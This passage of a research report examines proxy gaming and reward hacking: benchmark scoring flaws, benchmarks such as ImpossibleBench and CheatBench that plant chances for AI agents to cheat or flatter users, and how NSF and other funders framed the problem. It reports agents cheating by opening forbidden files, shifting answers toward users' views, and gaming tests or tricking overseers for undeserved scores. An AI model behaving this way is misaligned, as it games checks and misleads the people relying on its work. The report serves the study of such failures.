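Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0.24. A model that is always certain and right 90 percent of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better score of 0.10. A developer could therefore improve the Brier score by making a model more accurate, even if its calibration got worse.

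This would be proxy gaming if the developer exploited the gap on purpose, as the academics described in the agenda do with citation counts. But correlation alone does not establish gaming. A more capable model may really be more truthful, and truthfulness is just as valuable when it comes from a larger training run. Ren and colleagues answer that such gains need not reduce overall risk. On a test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where a higher score meant less dangerous knowledge, the correlations between score and capability ranged from −81 to −88 percent.

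Ren and colleagues also doubt that instructions for using a benchmark can prevent misuse. BBQ, a test for social bias, included "disambiguated" questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the disambiguated questions as a measure of safety. They recommend designing scores that capability alone does not raise, and reporting each new benchmark's correlation with capability. Random scores would also have a low correlation, so a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

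*Safetywashing* discusses proxy gaming under adversarial robustness, in a passage that Hendrycks wrote and that closely follows the wording of his 2023 talk. The passage lists the need for proxies that withstand optimization as one argument for robustness research. Its heading calls the arguments on both sides "dubious" because Ren and colleagues wanted to replace them with measurements. But their study includes no benchmark of proxies under optimization, so it could not measure whether that kind of robustness improves with capability.

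Later work adds two concerns about scores. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79 percent of the benchmarks it reviewed reduce safety to pass or fail, and points out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that scoring must resist gaming by the models being tested. When a model games its test, the model itself is the optimizer, and the newest benchmarks create this situation on purpose.

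### Reward-hacking benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives language models coding tasks with no honest solution. Any program that passes the tests must have cheated, so researchers do not have to judge each case. Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan wrote it with Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the agenda. They call the behaviour "reward hacking" and do not use the agenda's four areas to categorise anything. Carlini worked on both, but that is not evidence that the benchmark grew out of the agenda.

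EvilGenie (2025), another set of coding tasks, also uses the term "reward hacking". None of its three authors worked on the agenda, so the connection is only a similar subject. Benchmarks usually use this older term. Of five earlier or concurrent benchmarks that Phan and colleagues list by name, four have "reward hacking" in their titles and none has "proxy gaming".

CheatBench uses several names for proxy gaming. It uses "reward gaming" in its title, "cheating" in its results, and "proxy gaming" as the heading for the older research behind it. Under that heading, Phan and colleagues cite the agenda for treating the brittleness of proxies as a concrete safety concern, which matches the agenda's own classification of proxy gaming under brittle objectives. They also cite Pan's 2022 study and the gold reward-model experiments. The benchmark's ten categories are kinds of work, such as mathematics,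 board games and software engineering. The Center's research list assigns most of its technical papers to an area such as robustness, but does not assign CheatBench to one.

Most of the tasks call for honest work but include a planted opportunity to cheat. In one, an agent must work out from visual clues where someone took a photograph, but a file elsewhere on the computer contains the coordinates. The agent may notice a reference to the file, but trying to read it counts as cheating. Sycophancy is scored by how far an agent shifts its estimate toward the user's view. If it raises its estimate of an event's probability from 50 to 60 percent because the user expects the event, it scores 20 percent, since it has moved a fifth of the way to 100. The nine agents tested had average scores across the ten categories ranging from 11.2 percent, for Claude Opus 5.5, to 77.9 percent, for Grok 4.7.

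Phan and colleagues designed CheatBench partly to avoid a weakness of impossible tasks. A model that finds contradictory tests may repair them and tell the user, which is not dishonest. CheatBench's tasks therefore look achievable and make clear what the user expects. As a result, the benchmark measures breaches of the user's expectations, whereas the agenda's concept depends on a gap between score and goal. The boat in CoastRunners gamed its score without breaking any rule it could have understood, so it would be odd to call it a cheat. An agent that opens the file of coordinates counts as cheating even if its final answer is wrong and scores nothing.

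Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. A developer could lower the score by training an agent to avoid suspicious files, but the agent might be just as likely as before to exploit a scoring error that nobody had planted.

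## Did research funding follow the agenda's account of proxy gaming?

Funders took up the agenda's calls for robustness and monitoring much more clearly than its account of proxy gaming. The main example is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a grant programme that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened in February 2023 with the philanthropic partners Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Hendrycks helped negotiate the programme, and parts of its call for proposals closely match the agenda's wording. NSF's summaries of the first eleven awards do not mention faulty rewards or objectives, but at least two later projects deal with them directly. Other funders usually call the problem "reward hacking" and differ on which area of research it belongs to.

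### The NSF programme

In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 awards. NSF defines a learning-enabled system as any system with machine-learning components, such as a self-driving car. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. Larger ones could receive up to $1.5 million over four years but had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, equal to a quarter of the planned total.

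Hendrycks announced the call at the end of his talk on 26 February 2023. He said getting it through had taken "a year of negotiation" and help from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. NSF posted the text the next day. Hendrycks did not say who else took part or who wrote which passages.

Open Philanthropy helped bring about the call for proposals, but NSF alone decided who received the money. NSF programme officers chose the reviewers, usually three to ten experts from outside the agency, and Open Philanthropy and the other partner could only observe. Neither partner's employees could join a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

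### How closely the call matches the agenda

| Subject | Agenda | NSF call |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for concern | Systems "are rapidly increasing in size, are acquiring new capabilities" | Systems "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities" |
| Testing | "trained and tested pointwise using specific cases" | "evaluated pointwise with respect to a fixed test set" |
| Robustness | Systems that "endure extreme, unusual, or adversarial events" | Systems that are "robust to extreme events" |
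| Monitoring | "monitor agent behavior for unexpected activity" | "monitoring them for anomalous and unsafe behavior" |
| Unintended goals | "competent errors" | "competently achieving unintended objectives" |

Both texts open with the same developments, which are larger systems, new capabilities and use in high-stakes settings, in that order. The word "pointwise", which here means one test case at a time, is also good evidence of borrowing because few writers would choose it independently. Both texts mention "unknown unknowns" and tail risks (rare events with extreme effects), but these terms are weak evidence because they are common in safety writing.

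NSF ruled out proposals that would increase safety mainly by improving standard measures such as accuracy. This rule is closer to Hendrycks's later work than to the agenda. Woodside and Hendrycks had adopted a similar rule in 2022, and Hendrycks argued for it again in his 2023 talk.

NSF came closest to describing proxy gaming with the phrase "competently achieving unintended objectives", which it listed as a silent failure, meaning one that produces no crash or obvious error. The phrase fits the boat in CoastRunners, but it also fits the agenda's flight-booking assistant, whose mistakes Hendrycks and colleagues call "competent errors". It is closer to that passage, which comes under robustness, than to the one on proxy gaming. An applicant could have used the phrase for either problem, but more varied training might help the assistant, whereas correcting the boat's behavior required a better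 scoring rule.

NSF put most weight on precise specifications. Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, list their assumptions about its environment, and provide a way to check how far the system met the standard. This suits a property such as never exceeding the speed limit, but it is less useful when nobody can write the goal down, because a precise specification may itself be a proxy. If engineers proved that a racing boat never hits another boat, they would rule out the collisions in CoastRunners, but the boat could still circle in the lagoon because the specification does not require it to race.

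### Were robust reward models out of scope?

NSF also excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". This exclusion might seem to cover the agenda's first remedy for proxy gaming, because the agenda treats defending learned rewards as a form of adversarial robustness.

Work on proxy gaming was probably not excluded as research on securing systems against adversaries. Such research usually aims to protect a system from people who want to misuse or damage it, whereas a policy in training is part of the system that developers are building. NSF also wanted researchers to establish safety in "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic) operating environments", and a policy that searches for a reward model's errors is such an environment for that model. NSF named robustness first among its examples of safety and noted that the examples were not exhaustive.

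One of the first NSF awards supports this reading. In the CRASH project, researchers at the University of Virginia planned to generate rare but realistic traffic scenarios that make self-driving software fail, then improve the software so that the failures do not recur. Adversarial training of a reward model follows the same pattern of finding failures and correcting them. NSF was evidently willing to fund adversarial search as a way of testing safety.

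The exclusion may still have discouraged people from applying. The agenda encouraged specialists in adversarial examples to work on learned rewards, but a specialist who read the NSF call would have found a topic very close to their own among the exclusions. To apply, they might have had to avoid the agenda's term for the work.

### The first round of awards

NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first round. Most of NSF's project summaries match the agenda's robustness or monitoring research areas. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison set out to detect data unlike what a system normally receives. A Princeton team planned to monitor robots continuously and intervene when necessary. Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed stress tests to see how learning systems in power grids perform in rare events.

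None of the 11 summaries describes a reward or objective that fails to represent what people want, though two come fairly close. Harvard researchers sought mathematical assurance that systems would not stray from their intended behaviour, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois mentioned alignment with human values among the benefits of checking AI programs for safety. But the second project is mainly about verifying and enforcing constraints, which someone must first choose.

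Even the award most directly about reinforcement learning appears to take the reward as given. Researchers at Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State proposed to use distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates the whole range of rewards an action might bring rather than just the average. This helps an agent avoid actions that usually bring high rewards but occasionally end in disaster, provided that the reward reflects the disaster. If a boat reliably scored well by circling in the lagoon, the method would rate circling as both high-reward and safe.

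### Later awards on rewards and norms

Investigators from both rounds of the programme met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists 21 short talks by them, and two of the titles clearly concern faulty rewards or objectives. Neither project was among the first 11. Some of the other 19 projects may also include work on rewards, since titles are only a rough guide. Two in 21 is not obviously too few for one of the agenda's twelve problems, although the agenda gave proxy gaming its highest grade for importance.

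Daniel Brown of the University of Utah leads one of the two projects, which has $439,425 in funding for 2024 to 2027. His slides start from the premise that objectives are hard to specify and human input is messy. *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (Brown, 2025) sets three research goals.

The first is to find probabilistic bounds on performance when a system learns its reward from human feedback of any type. In general, such a bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

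J(π*, R) − J(π, R) ≤ ε,

where R is the true reward, π is the trained policy and π* is the best possible policy. If δ is 0.05 and ε is 5, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the policy falls no more than 5 points short of the best. That confidence depends on assumptions about how people's feedback relates to what they want. If they systematically approve of the wrong things, the bound may fail.

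Brown's second goal is to develop unit tests for rewards and policies. Programmers use unit tests to check small parts of a program against known answers. A test for the boat race might place the boat just short of the finish line, with a target behind the boat, and check which way it turns. The agenda similarly recommended regularly testing learned rewards for loopholes.

The third goal is to train policies that perform acceptably even when the reward is uncertain. A cautious developer could judge each policy by its worst result across all plausible reward functions. This resembles using the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models, and it too is vulnerable to errors that all the functions share.

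The other project is a collaboration among Oregon State University, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In *No Bad Surprises*, Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues (2025) want to reduce surprises that arise when an agent's norms differ from those its designers expect. Their example is a self-driving car that avoids traffic cones, as its designers wanted, but swerves dangerously to do so, breaking a rule they took for granted.

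They plan to write such norms in deontic logic, a formal language for what an agent must or may do, and to use them as constraints on an agent that maximizes reward. They expect the resulting design process to guarantee that the agent will obey every norm it is given. The guarantee cannot cover norms that nobody wrote down, so they also plan to generate norms that would surprise an engineer, hoping to find the gaps beforehand. For failures that remain, they propose monitors that detect or predict violations while the system runs. The project therefore combines a better objective with monitoring, although the unwanted behaviour it targets need not come from an optimizer exploiting a proxy.

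A robot can learn from people without learning a reward. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* was awarded $1,499,417, more than three times Brown's award. Its title refers to learning a safe policy from demonstrations, which could avoid the need to write a reward by hand. A robot that copies people may still learn the wrong lesson, but it has no hand-written reward to exploit.

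The researchers' backgrounds help to explain why so few projects concerned the choice of objective. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report on the Pennsylvania meeting, most of the investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical equipment) or formal methods (mathematical techniques for checking systems). Engineers in these fields often start from a stated requirement and check whether a system meets it. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) reported that two of the first awards involved faculty from GRASP, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. The meeting's organisers invited researchers from machine-learning theory and language processing to broaden the discussion, which included a working group on attacks and defences.

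### Names and categories used by other funders

Open Philanthropy was seeking work on the problem before it joined the NSF programme. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, a 2021 call with a January 2022 deadline, defines reward hacking as finding decisions that score well on the explicit reward function but are unintended and undesired. It treats this as a case of inadequate feedback, which arises when people cannot easily judge the consequences of complex behaviour. That explanation fits a reward model for long reports better than it fits CoastRunners, where anyone watching could see that the boat was not racing.

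Like the agenda, the 2021 call separates the problem from its remedies, listing reward hacking under measuring and forecasting risks and giving techniques for improving human feedback their own heading. But better feedback mainly produces a better proxy, whereas the agenda emphasized defending the proxy and monitoring the optimizer. In his detailed description of the work on measuring risks, Steinhardt asked whether small errors in a reward model could cause large losses and whether more capable optimizers made them worse. He, Pan and Bhatia studied much the same question in 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists $14,459,002 in grants that the organization recommended from the call in April 2022, more than NSF's whole first round.

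Open Philanthropy's 2025 *A Call for AI Safety Research* introduced a broader programme with 21 research areas. One was "reward hacking of human oversight", in which AI systems trick people into giving them undeserved scores. This closely resembles the agenda's account of human approval as a proxy. Open Philanthropy grouped this area with other sophisticated misbehaviour by language models and made adversarial machine learning a separate category.

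Schmidt Sciences, which also paid for the SafeBench prizes, supports a project called "Preventing Reward Hacking at Inference-Time with Reinforcement Learning". Of the 47 project titles featured in the organization's *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, it is the only one that names the problem. The project is listed under inference-time compute, the computing a model uses while it answers a question. That heading describes when the problem occurs but does not classify it as alignment or robustness. Schmidt Sciences also warns that many evaluations fail under optimization pressure, which is the agenda's concern about proxies applied to tests.

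In 2026 NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced AI Forge, a national security research programme whose three main areas are interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness covers systems that keep working under "deliberate attack from a thinking adversary". This is a marked change from 2023, when NSF excluded security against adversaries, but the adversary here is an enemy rather than a policy being trained. Work on gamed rewards might fit better under control, which includes gathering evidence that a model's behaviour is reliable.

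| Funder and year | Name for the problem | Category | Treatment of adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Reward hacking | Measuring and forecasting risks | No separate research direction |
| NSF, 2023 | Competently achieving unintended objectives | Silent failures | Security against them excluded |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Reward hacking of human oversight | Sophisticated misbehaviour | Separate category |
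| Schmidt Sciences | Reward hacking, in one project title | Inference-time compute | Several projects on attacks |
| NSF and DARPA, 2026 | None among the three main areas | None specified | One of the three main areas |

In a funding notice listed on OpenGrants, a site that collects them, researchers in Atlanta describe reward hacking as a core problem and propose to train agents directly on statements in temporal logic instead of numerical rewards. Such a statement might require a boat to cross the finish line eventually and never hit another boat. That would remove the incentive to circle for points, but a badly chosen statement could still leave out something people care about.

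### The evidence for influence

The evidence of influence is strongest for the text of the NSF call. Hendrycks reported at the time that he took part in the negotiations, and the shared wording supports his account. However, the call was a compromise among several parties, and it excludes adversaries, which are prominent in the agenda. No comparable evidence connects the agenda's passage on proxy gaming with the call. Even the phrase "competently achieving unintended objectives" has another plausible source, since Open Philanthropy had used "competent misgeneralization" in 2021.

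The agenda's influence on the research itself is harder to establish. The programme paid for work on robustness and monitoring, but researchers in control theory and formal methods had studied both for decades. In July 2021, two months before the agenda came out, Brown had also published a conference paper on verifying whether a system's values match a person's. NSF's money may have let him do more of this work, but the agenda did not give him the idea.

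Steinhardt worked on both the agenda and the 2021 Open Philanthropy call, but that doesn't show that the call followed the agenda. He had helped to describe reward hacking in 2016 and could have drawn on that work for both documents. The evidence is weaker still for Schmidt Sciences and AI Forge. They came later and address some of the same problems, but any funder that had followed the wider research on reward hacking and adversarial attacks would address them too.
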